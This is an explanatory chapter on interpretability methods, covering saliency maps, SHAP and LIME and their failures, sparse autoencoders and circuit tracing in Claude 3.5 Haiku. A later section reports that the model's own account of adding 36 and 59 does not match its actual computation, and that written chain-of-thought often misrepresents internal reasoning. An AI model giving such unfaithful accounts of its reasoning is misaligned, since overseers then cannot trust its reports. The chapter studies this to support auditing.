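A developer who can't find a hidden relation by reading the training data can examine the finished model's decisions instead. The most common tools for this are attribution methods, which take one output, such as a 90% probability of pneumonia, and give each input a score meant to show how much it contributed. For an image, software usually displays the scores as a heatmap over it, called a saliency map. For a loan application, the result is a short list of numbers, such as +0.3 for missed payments and −0.2 for income.

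### Slopes, surrogates and Shapley values

The simplest score is the gradient, $\partial S/\partial x_i$, which measures how much an output $S$ would rise if a pixel $x_i$ became slightly brighter. It is a slope like those used in training, but for an output and a pixel instead of the loss and a weight. Several methods modify this score. SmoothGrad averages the slopes over noisy copies of the picture. Gradient × Input multiplies each slope by the pixel's value. Integrated Gradients averages the slopes along a straight path from a baseline, such as a black image, and multiplies each average by the pixel's difference from the baseline. Guided Backpropagation discards negative slopes on the way back through the network, and GradCAM uses the slopes at the last convolutional layer to make a coarser map.

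LIME builds a local surrogate, a simple model that approximates the network near one input. It makes many altered copies of the input, for example by blanking out patches of a photograph, and records the network's output for each. It then fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original, and uses the model's coefficients as the scores.

SHAP borrows a formula from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, give the score of input $j$ as

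$$\Phi_j(x)=\sum_{J\subseteq [d]\setminus \{j\}}\frac{|J|!\,(d-|J|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(J\cup\{j\},x)-v(J,x)\bigr).$$

Here $d$ is the number of inputs, $[d]$ is the set of all inputs, and $J$ is any set of inputs that leaves out $j$, with $|J|$ members. The value $v(J,x)$ is the model's average output when the inputs in $J$ keep their actual values and the others take values from background data. The bracket is the change in this average from also fixing input $j$ at its actual value. The fraction weights that change by the probability that exactly the inputs in $J$ come before $j$ if one fixes the inputs one at a time in random order. A SHAP score is therefore the average change in output from fixing an input, taken over all possible orders. With 20 inputs there are more than 500,000 sets $J$ for each score, so programs often estimate the sum from a sample.

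### Two rules with the same scores

Suppose a bank's model checks loan applicants for two flags, a missed payment and an address in a certain district, and outputs 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval. It might refuse only applicants with both flags, or it might refuse anyone with either flag. The model refuses an applicant who has both, and an auditor wants to know whether she would have got the loan at a different address.

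With both flags off as the baseline, we switch the flags on one at a time. If the rule requires both flags, the first one switched on changes nothing and the second raises the output from 0 to 1. If either flag is enough, the first raises the output and the second changes nothing. Each flag comes first in one of the two possible orders, so its SHAP score is ½(0) + ½(1) when both flags are required and ½(1) + ½(0) when either is enough. Each flag therefore scores one half under either rule, but a different address would have got her the loan only under the rule that requires both.

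Other methods give each flag the following scores. Calculating slopes requires rules that are defined for flag values between 0 and 1, so the table uses $x_1x_2$ for the first rule and $x_1+x_2-x_1x_2$ for the second.

| Method | Both flags required | Either flag enough |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| LIME, equal weight on all four combinations | 0.5 | 0.5 |
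| LIME, no weight on the combination with both flags off | 1 | 0 |
| Slope at the applicant's own values | 1 | 0 |
| Actual drop in output when one flag is removed | 1 | 0 |

The slope happens to match the effect of removing a flag, but it can still mislead an auditor when either flag alone is enough to deny the loan. Both slopes are then 0, so the auditor might conclude that neither flag mattered, although the applicant would have got the loan if both flags had been absent.

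Using real applicants as the background changes the SHAP scores but doesn't solve the problem. If each flag independently applies to half of all applicants, the scores are 0.375 under the first rule and 0.125 under the second. But the second rule also gives 0.375 when each flag applies to about 13% of applicants. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) describes the fault as a failure to separate an input's own effect from its joint effect with other inputs. The auditor could answer the original question by changing the address and running the model again.

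### Where, what and why

A heatmap tends to blur the distinction between where a network found its evidence, what property it used there and why that property predicts the diagnosis. Suppose the map for a chest X-ray is brightest near the left shoulder. That suggests the network found its evidence there, but the property it used could be the density of the bone, the lettering of a hospital tag or a slight brightness left by one type of machine. If it was the tag, someone still has to find out why the tag predicts pneumonia, perhaps because it comes from an intensive care ward. Experiments on the image can identify the property, but explaining why it predicts the disease requires knowledge of the hospital.

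Even the first question may have no useful answer. When researchers covered the salient regions of chest X-rays, networks could still recognize patients' race, because the signal was spread across the picture. A network can also react to something missing. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a classifier that learned to recognize sheep by an artificial patch in the training pictures and often labeled sheep without the patch as cows. GradCAM could not mark the patch in a misclassified picture because the patch was not there. Finding the cause required tracing the error to particular training images.

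### Maps that survive random weights

A map that explains a network should change when the network does. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back to the input. They compared the new map with the original at each stage. They used a large classifier of everyday photographs and smaller networks trained on images of handwritten digits and clothing.

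The gradient and GradCAM maps changed as the network lost what it had learned. The maps from Guided Backpropagation, alone or combined with GradCAM, hardly changed. Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input gave mixed results. A bird's outline remained visible after the researchers had randomized many layers, but the ranking of pixels from most negative to most positive almost immediately stopped correlating with the original, a change that someone looking at the picture would have missed.

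In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until they had memorized over 95% of the training set. These networks had learned nothing general about what the pictures showed, but some of their maps still traced the digits convincingly. Multiplying by the input explains part of this. The background of a digit image is zero, so Gradient × Input scores it zero whatever the network has learned. The maps that failed the tests also resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no network.

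*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that the outcome of the sanity checks depends on the images used. If an image contains only one object, a good map and a bad one may both outline it. The paper therefore used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, Guided Backpropagation marked the right object, and its maps differed clearly from those of a random network. This weakens the case against Guided Backpropagation, but it also means that a method's success on one kind of image is little evidence that it will succeed on another.

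Recent work has made the original worry more serious. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested a well-known success of the attribution method LRP, which had highlighted a photographer's watermark that a classifier was using to recognize horses. They added a translucent watermark to pictures of cats and dogs in three ways.

| Training pictures | AUC on similar pictures | AUC when the watermark was equally common in both classes |
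|---|---|---|
| Watermark on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Watermark on half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermark | 0.90 | 0.87 |

The drop from 0.92 to 0.79 shows that the first group of networks relied on the watermark as a shortcut, but the heatmaps did not distinguish these networks from the others. All five attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients and two versions of LRP, gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance, regardless of which pictures the network had trained on. Whether the test picture had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this measure, while whether the watermark had been informative or merely common in training explained 2% or 3%. When Clark and colleagues reversed the color code so that higher numbers meant darker pixels, two of the methods gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it,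 although the pictures looked the same.

A high score for the watermark was not always wrong. Networks that had never trained with one did slightly worse when it appeared, so it must have affected their outputs. Clark and colleagues also ignored the sign of the scores, although the 2018 tests had found Integrated Gradients most responsive when the sign was kept, and they did not test plain gradients or GradCAM. But a developer who saw the bright watermark would have concluded that the network had learned a shortcut, which would have been wrong for two of the three groups.

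### Looking for a signal nobody suspects

Those experimenters knew about the watermark because they had put it there. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help someone who doesn't already suspect such a signal. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background to the training pictures of one class. To check that the network relied on the signal, they added it to new pictures that the network had put in other classes, and counted the network as relying on it if more than 85% switched to the signal's class. In a normal network, fewer than 10% switched.

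The next table compares each method's maps of tagged pictures with an ideal map that marks only the tag. A value of 1 means the two maps are identical.

| Method | Hand X-rays, network relies on tag | Hand X-rays, normal network | Dogs, network relies on tag | Dogs, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
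| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The methods marked the tag in pictures that contained it, both when the network relied on it and when it did not. For dogs, the gradient maps of normal networks matched the ideal map slightly better than those of networks that used the tag. None of the methods reliably showed when a network relied on the blurred background, which has no obvious shape to mark.

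A user who does not suspect the tag may look only at pictures without it. On clean hand X-rays, three of the four methods gave maps with only weak similarity (0.35 to 0.39) between the two kinds of network, so the hidden reliance may have left some trace. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown signals, and proposes a way to measure this. But a measurable difference between two networks is of limited help to a developer who has no normal version to compare theirs with.

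Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, how strongly they would recommend a dog classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The median for a network that relied on a planted signal was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps. A normal network got 4 either way. The maps made people somewhat more wary of the faulty network, but not enough to reject it. Telling people about possible planted signals did not improve the result for SmoothGrad. The median fell to 2 only when people used a method that tests for concepts the user defines in advance and knew what to test.

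### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of these, 22 almost always applied several explanation methods to the same decision, and 21 had often got conflicting results. The interviewees cared mainly about which features ranked highest, their order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction.

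Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures of agreement and used them to compare six explanation methods on four datasets. Feature agreement is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts only the shared features that are in the same position in both. For a network that sorts news stories by topic, they compared the top 11 words, about a quarter of an average text. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Agreement was higher on a dataset about criminal defendants, but that dataset has only seven features, so two random lists of five would share 71% of their entries on average.

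For photographs, how well the methods agreed depended on whether they scored regions or single pixels. LIME and a version of SHAP, which both scored regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90. The rank correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which both scored pixels, was 0.001. In 86% of responses to an online study of about two dozen practitioners, people either resolved such conflicts by arbitrary rules, such as preferring a favorite method, or did not know how to resolve them.

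Some of these conflicts arise because the methods measure different things, so both scores can be right. Suppose a linear model adds 2 points of risk for each missed payment, and an applicant has missed none. The gradient gives missed payments a score of 2, because one more would add 2 points. Gradient × Input gives them a score of 0, because they added nothing to this applicant's risk. The methods divided the same way in the data on defendants. The gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input agreed closely with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other.

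Work in 2026 has largely adopted this explanation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many failures to choices that researchers leave unstated, such as the baseline, and proposes what they should report. *GRANITE* (2026) attributes disagreement to the way methods handle correlated inputs and joint effects, and looks for groups of cases in which the explanations agree. But *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which examines flood detection from radar images, warns that methods can agree and all be wrong. In the loan example, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and one version of LIME agreed perfectly but did not show what effect a different address would have.

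Explanations can also conflict because the models differ. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made the same prediction for the same case, across 20 datasets. In 76.8% of the pairs, the models differed on at least one of their top three features, and in 8.0% they had none in common. For some people in census data, sex was among the top three features in a logistic regression but not in a model built from decision trees. An audit for sex discrimination would flag only the logistic regression, and that could be correct, since two models can make the same prediction using different features.

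*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete when two inputs carry almost the same information. If the inputs include readings from two thermometers in one room, one trained network may rely on the first thermometer and an equally accurate network on the second. A faithful ranking must then differ between the networks, while a stable ranking must stay the same when someone retrains the model. A stable ranking can avoid putting the thermometers in the wrong order for one of the networks only by leaving them tied, and it is then incomplete because it doesn't rank every pair of inputs.

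### What the scores cannot determine

Bilodeau and colleagues proved a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, final version 2024). Their theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output, and linear if its scores for a sum of models are the sums of its scores for each model. The theorem also requires that the model could be any member of a moderately rich class of functions, a condition that neural networks easily meet. Under these conditions, someone who uses the scores to infer how the model behaves can do no better than guess at random.

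An input can get the same score in two models that respond to small changes in it in opposite ways. Suppose each model has one input. The first model's output equals its input. The second model's output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 0.25, then falls steadily, passing 0.5 when the input is 0.5. For an input of 0.5 and a baseline of 0, both outputs are 0.5 higher than at the baseline. A complete method's scores must add up to that difference, so every complete method gives the input a score of 0.5 in both models. But raising the input slightly would increase the first model's output and decrease the second's.

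The theorem proves that SHAP scores alone can't rule out the bad cases, not that SHAP is wrong about any particular network. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a precise question and then running the model repeatedly on inputs changed to test it, which can work better than elaborate attribution methods.

Plain gradients are not complete, so that theorem doesn't cover them, but they have a similar weakness. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it rules out at least one pattern of predictions for other cases that the prediction alone had left open. Gradients fail even this very low standard if all we know about the model is that it is a smooth function. We can bend any smooth function in a tiny region around the explained case to give it any slope there, without changing its predictions for any given finite set of other cases. The slope becomes informative if there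 is a known limit on how fast it can change. SHAP is likewise informative for decision trees if their depth is limited, but not if it is unlimited.

Günther and colleagues proved these results for tabular data, not images. A real network is also one particular function, and its developer may know a lot about how smooth that function is. The person who receives the explanation usually doesn't know this, and the scores don't include it.

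### From a heatmap to an experiment

One repair is to supply the missing information. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a doctor using a model that predicts heart disease. Age has a SHAP score of −0.22 for a 43-year-old patient and about 0 for patients aged 53, so the doctor might conclude that the model would predict a higher risk if the patient were older. That conclusion is safe only if the model adds up a separate contribution from each input. In one of the paper's examples, the SHAP scores for age were higher for older patients in a group of similar patients, but the predicted risk fell when the researchers raised one patient's age and changed nothing else. The scores of other features also changed.

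The card proposed by Günther and colleagues therefore adds a direct test. For the patient's 50 nearest neighbors in the data, it varies the age, runs the model again and shows the range of changes in the prediction. The doctor can treat the SHAP plot as a fair guide for such patients only if the range is narrow. The test works because it adds an intervention to the explanation, which supports the advice of Bilodeau and colleagues.

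Defenders of attribution can accept most of these findings, because they need heatmaps only as a source of hypotheses. Researchers have used LIME to argue that a classifier recognized wolves by the snow behind them, and have used heatmaps to guide searches for markers of disease in the retina. A single map is weak evidence, but a developer can compare thousands. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes SpRAy, a method that sorts the maps for a large set of pictures into groups. If the maps in one group all highlight the same corner, they may reveal a tag that nobody had noticed, provided some of the pictures contain it.

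The developer can then test the suspicion as Adebayo and colleagues did, by adding the tag to other pictures and counting how many change class. If almost none do, the heatmap was a false lead and the developer has lost only some time. If most do, the developer has shown, independently of the heatmap, that the network relies on the tag. The approach suits artifacts that have a definite location and that someone can paste in or crop out. It helps much less with a signal that fills the whole image and that no one can name, such as the one for race in chest X-rays.

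## Explaining a decision from the network's internal features

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain what a network calculates from its inputs, which scoring the inputs does not show. They look for the features inside the network and trace how they combine into an output. Most of this research concerns language models, whose individual units are often hard to name because of superposition. Researchers therefore usually start by looking for better building blocks than the units.

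### Training a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the activity of the first. Let $x$ be the list of $n$ numbers that makes up a language model's activity at one layer and one token. The autoencoder has a dictionary of $m$ directions, $d_1$ to $d_m$, where $m$ is often 16 to 64 times $n$. Its encoder calculates a coefficient $z_j$, zero or positive, for each direction. Its decoder multiplies each direction by its coefficient and adds up the results to get $\hat{x}=\sum_j z_j d_j$, plus a constant offset. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard loss as

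$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1\Big].$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is the sum of the coefficients multiplied by a number $\lambda$ that the developer chooses. For example, an activity of (3, 4) equals 3 times the direction (1, 0) plus 4 times (0, 1), for a penalty of $7\lambda$. If the dictionary also contains (0.6, 0.8), then 5 times that direction gives the same activity with a penalty of only $5\lambda$, so training favors the description with one active feature. The penalty also makes the coefficients slightly too small. With $\lambda=1$, the best coefficient is 4.5 instead of 5, because the reduction adds 0.25 to the squared error but takes 0.5 off the penalty. A newer design called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest coefficients.

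Training produces directions but doesn't describe what they represent. To label a feature, researchers look at the texts that activate it most strongly and describe what they have in common. Language models now do most of this work. Korznikov and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 such texts per feature and had it write a short description. A second copy of the model then used the description to guess which of 100 new texts would activate the feature. Half of the new texts did, so random guessing would score 0.5.

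According to Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, a dictionary typically has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, and people check perhaps a hundred of them by hand. They point out that language models both write and grade the features' labels, and that there are no correct labels to compare them with. They suggest collecting several independent labels for each feature and having a person review the features whose labels disagree.

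Labeling also requires a person or model to identify what the examples have in common. If a feature carried the signal for race in chest X-rays, the images that activated it might look unremarkable to a radiologist. An autoencoder could reduce the signal to a single number, which would make experiments much easier, but the feature would still be unlabeled.

### From features to an account of one answer

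A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information from one token to another, and MLP layers, which process the information at each token. To trace a calculation through these layers, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). The transcoder learns to predict the output of each MLP layer, and each of its features can contribute to all later MLP layers. Its features can therefore stand in for part of the calculation, whereas an autoencoder's features only describe activity at one point. The group's largest transcoder, for the 2024 language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active at each token.

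For a given prompt, the researchers draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the likely outputs, and error nodes, which supply whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. With the error nodes included and attention fixed as it was in the original run, this substitute gives exactly the model's output on that prompt. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the weight

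$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of its connection to $t$. If one feature has activity 2 and strength 1.5, and another has activity 4 and strength −0.5, their edges are 3 and −2, and together they give $t$ an input of 1. Even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so a program removes the nodes with little influence on the output. This usually cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and the share of the behavior explained by about 20%. The researchers label the features that remain and group similar ones by hand.

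The graph describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, researchers change a feature's activity in the original model and check whether the later features and the output change as the graph predicts. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered Austin. The graph had a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin, as well as a more direct path. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the ones for California, Haiku answered Sacramento. This is strong evidence for the Texas step, because the hypothesis predicted a specific new answer.

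Most of the tests are less precise than the graphs. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features at once and often pushed them to negative values, which never occur in normal operation. They also tended to choose the range of layers where the change had the largest effect. But they chose the labels and groups before measuring any effects, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results. The influence of one feature on another, as calculated from the graph, had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching the first feature off. Several groups have since rebuilt the method for open models such as Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B, according to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such features.

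### Adding 36 and 59

Two-digit addition is a good test case because there are only 10,000 problems with numbers from 0 to 99, so researchers can record which ones activate each feature. Ameisen and colleagues traced how Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum by adding a number near 36 to one near 60 to get a total near 92. A parallel path used only the last digits, with a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" that led to "the sum ends in 5". Together, the two paths gave 95. The estimate can be rough because 95 is 3 away from 92, while the next closest number ending in 5 is 85, which is 7 away.

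When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, Haiku confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, since 6 plus 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91.

Lindsey and colleagues then asked Haiku how it had got 95. It answered that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, as children learn to do at school. The graph for this conversation contained the same features and the same two parallel paths as before.

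The answer of 98 is consistent with carrying, since 9 plus 9 also carries a 1. Suppressing the last-digit path left the rough estimate mostly intact, which is better evidence against carrying. In the school method, the tens depend on the carry from the ones, so disturbing the ones should also affect the tens. The graph is incomplete and may leave out some carrying, but Haiku's explanation does not describe the calculation found in the experiments.

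The last-digit feature works the same way outside arithmetic problems. It was active when Haiku had to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. That volume appeared in 1995, 36 years after 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, Haiku predicted 1998. This result makes the label much more credible than a set of similar-looking examples would.

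### What a model's own explanation is worth

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to two different kinds of learning. The model learned to add because training rewarded correct sums, however it calculated them. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people had written. Nothing in this process requires the model's explanation to match its calculation. Carrying the 1 accurately describes how a person would get 95, so a reader who checked only whether the explanation was sensible would accept it.

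Reasoning models write out a longer chain of steps before they answer, so this explanation can influence the answer. Experimenters can test whether the explanation is faithful without looking inside the model. They ask a question with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favors answer C, and check whether the reasoning mentions the hint when the hint has changed the answer. They also need to allow for answers that match the hint by chance. If a model picks C in 5% of runs without the hint and 40% with it, about one in eight of the C answers given with the hint would probably have occurred anyway, and the reasoning for those need not mention it.

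Lindsey and colleagues say that a model's written reasoning often misrepresents its internal reasoning, and warn that relying on written reasoning may not be acceptable in medicine. A hint test can reveal that an explanation left out a cause, but finding what the model calculated instead takes a method that examines its internal activity.

### What the features leave out

The transcoder for Haiku had an average reconstruction error of 21.7%, and the one for a smaller 18-layer model had 11.5%. Errors of this size are common. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) found that public autoencoders for three small language models left between 6% and 22% of the variance unexplained.

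Such errors compound over several steps. If features account for 80% of the input at each of two steps, they account for only 64% of the whole path. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' graphs for the smaller model, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt and the rest to error nodes. When the transcoder replaced the MLP layers, with no error nodes, its most likely next token matched the smaller model's on only half of the test prompts. The test excluded prompts on which the model gave its answer a very high probability, so the match rate on ordinary text is probably higher.

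The features sometimes miss the most important part of the computation. Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled letters, for malware, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace why it refused. A safety auditor would be especially interested in unusual prompts like this one, but a dictionary trained on ordinary text is likely to handle them badly.

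Holding the attention layers fixed leaves another gap in the graph. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph linked its answer "B" to features on the tokens after "(B)". It didn't show how Haiku had recognized 1945 as the right year, because that step ran through attention. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published cases from that quarter.

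### Random directions that score almost as well

An autoencoder can reconstruct a model's activity well without finding the features the model uses. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial data, where they knew the true features. Each example had 100 numbers and combined about 20 of 3,200 features. They gave four autoencoder designs the right dictionary size and number of active features.

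When all features were equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them. The other three designs found almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, all four designs explained 71% of the variance. TopK then found 43% of the features and the others found 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

The true features of a real language model are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with partly random ones. In the main baseline, each direction started at random and had to stay close to its starting point, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8.

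| Test | Fully trained | Kept near random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of guesses from feature labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy in recognizing a concept, such as sentiment, from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact about a subject without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Even with this restriction, the baseline could learn a great deal. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a target at right angles to that starting point, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, explained variance fell to 0.58 and the score for changing facts fell to about 0.6, so training the directions does improve both measures.

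In one setting, even directions that were fully fixed instead of trained recognized concepts as well as the trained ones, with both scoring 0.70. In a dictionary of 73,728 features, almost any concept will correlate with some feature by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a rejection of sparse autoencoders. If a label predicts when a feature is active, an auditor has only weak evidence that the model uses that feature.

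### A cutoff that decides which features count

A TopK autoencoder might keep 16 of its 32,768 features for each token. Every other feature gets a coefficient of zero, even if its score fell just short of the cutoff. Li defines a feature's margin as the distance its score would have to move for the feature to enter or leave the selection.

Small margins can make attribution graphs inaccurate, because these graphs predict an intervention's effect on the features that were active beforehand. When Li switched off one feature at a time, the autoencoder one layer later selected a different set of features in 74% to 89% of cases. On one pair of autoencoders, the standard graph's predictions had a median error of 0.739, where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than predicting no change. When Li used the predicted scores to select the features again, the error fell to 0.121.

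The corrected graph, however, was worse at predicting what the language model would do. In Li's test on the model's choice between singular and plural verbs, the average error was 0.146 with the standard graph, 0.285 with the corrected one, and 0.237 for a prediction of no change. When features enter or leave the selection, the autoencoder's reconstruction changes more than the model's real activity, and a change in the reconstruction error cancels the excess. The corrected graph accurately predicted the autoencoder's changes, including those that did not occur in the model.

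The cutoff also makes the account depend on the autoencoder's training run. Li trained autoencoders for the same language model from six random starts. Only about 20% of the directions in one run closely matched a single direction in another, and the rest were combinations of several. Using such combinations, Li could reconstruct 85% of one run's graph from all of another run's features, but only 47% from its active features. Much of the information was the same, but it was divided among different features, many of which fell just below the cutoff. An auditor who read only the active features could get a noticeably different account of the same model from each run.

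Rewording a sentence can have a similar effect. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a feature stayed active when a text was paraphrased. Common features stayed active at least 95% of the time, but the rate for rare features fell from 65.0% to 58.5% as the researchers enlarged the dictionary and allowed more features to be active at once. This drop was mainly due to the number of active features. Raising that number from 32 to 128 lowered the rate for rare features from 64.5% to 49.7%, even though it improved reconstruction.

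The selection rule clearly matters, because the features closest to the cutoff dropped out 94.1% of the time and those farthest from it only 0.6%. A training method aimed at this problem raised the rate for rare features by 8.8 percentage points. Li's results also suggest that the selection rule matters, since the standard graph's median error was only 0.075 for autoencoders that kept every feature with a positive score. However, some rare features may respond to particular words, and those features should disappear when the words change.

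### One label for many features

Even a stable feature may have a label too general to distinguish it from other features. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examined 722 features that experts had labeled by hand in two language models. The experts had used only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 features in 18 layers. On average, knowing a feature's label still left uncertainty equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely features.

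The most common labels in this collection all concern grammar, so the overlap is probably larger than it would be in a random sample. Some of the overlap is harmless, since features in different layers can do related jobs. But the experts recorded differences in their notes that the label omits. For example, one "plural nouns" feature was active in algebra and another in scientific texts. McCann proposes testing whether a label helps someone distinguish texts that activate a feature from texts that activate a similar one.

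A label can also be too broad for what a feature does. Ameisen and colleagues looked for a feature that was active on all twelve prompts that Haiku completed with the word "during". They found none, although many features could have been labeled "say 'during'". They also mislabeled arithmetic features when they worked from ordinary text. They labeled a feature for "6 plus 9" as "the sum ends in 5", and corrected this only because they could check the feature against all 10,000 problems. Features that seem to concern something like refusing a request can't be checked this way.

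### Different circuits for the same behavior

A circuit is a set of features or units and the connections through which they produce a behavior. Several circuits can fit the same behavior. Suppose a network answers yes only if A, B and C are all present. It might first calculate $u$, which is 1 if A and B are both present, and then check $u$ together with C, or it might check all three at once. The two circuits give the same answer on all eight possible inputs, so comparing their outputs can't tell them apart. But only the first circuit calculates $u$, so changing $u$ directly can reveal whether the network uses it. If B and C are present and A is not, setting $u$ to 1 changes that network's answer from no to yes.

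*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that a cross-layer transcoder could misrepresent how a small logical network worked. The network's true circuit was known, and the transcoder could replace a multi-step calculation with a sum of one-step calculations that gave the same outputs. The sparsity penalty can encourage this because a one-step account may need fewer active features. The paper also gives preliminary evidence that cross-layer transcoders and the simpler per-layer kind sometimes give sharply different accounts of the same behavior in real language models.

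Ameisen and colleagues describe two graphs they made of a model's response to an analogy between Zagreb and Copenhagen. The graph made with per-layer transcoders had a chain of seven Copenhagen features, and it showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other. The graph made with cross-layer transcoders reduced the chain to features in the first layer, which made it easier to read but hid the mutual strengthening. If the features really do strengthen each other in the model, the simpler graph is less faithful.

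Two circuits proposed for the same behavior need not conflict, since a model can use both. Haiku, for example, found the capital of Texas by a two-step path and a shortcut at the same time. Two circuits can also describe one calculation at different levels of detail. They conflict only if they predict different results for the same intervention, so an auditor who has both should look for such an intervention.

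### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

Many of these problems come from the dictionary, but Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a dictionary may not always be necessary. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses the right verb form after a subject, such as "are" after "The parents". They ranked the individual neurons in the model's MLP layers by their contribution to the choice, then set all but the highest-ranked to their average activity. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb. When they instead replaced the activity of those 200, nearly all of the preference disappeared.

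Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of neurons were about as small as circuits made of autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had favored autoencoders partly because those comparisons used the output of a whole MLP layer, which mixes its neurons' contributions. Using each neuron's own activity made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better ranking method closed the remaining gap. Arora and colleagues also repeated the task of naming the capital of the state that contains a given city. They found small groups of neurons that linked the city to its state, and they could change the answer by altering those neurons' activity.

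Neurons are part of the model, so they leave no reconstruction error and do not change when someone trains a new dictionary. But a small circuit can still be hard to interpret, because each of the 200 neurons may respond to unrelated things in other texts. The result is good evidence that superposition does not always spread a behavior over a huge number of units. It does not show that more complicated behavior is equally compact, because verb agreement in short, regular sentences is a simple task.

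Attribution graphs can also be useful when they are incomplete. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via its Computational Graph* reports that a classifier could detect errors in a model's reasoning from the structure of the model's attribution graphs. The patterns that indicated errors differed between kinds of task, so a detector trained on one kind might miss errors in another. The paper also reports that changing individual features chosen through this analysis corrected faulty reasoning, which is evidence that those features play some part in how the model reasons.

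### Is the tool at fault, or the network?

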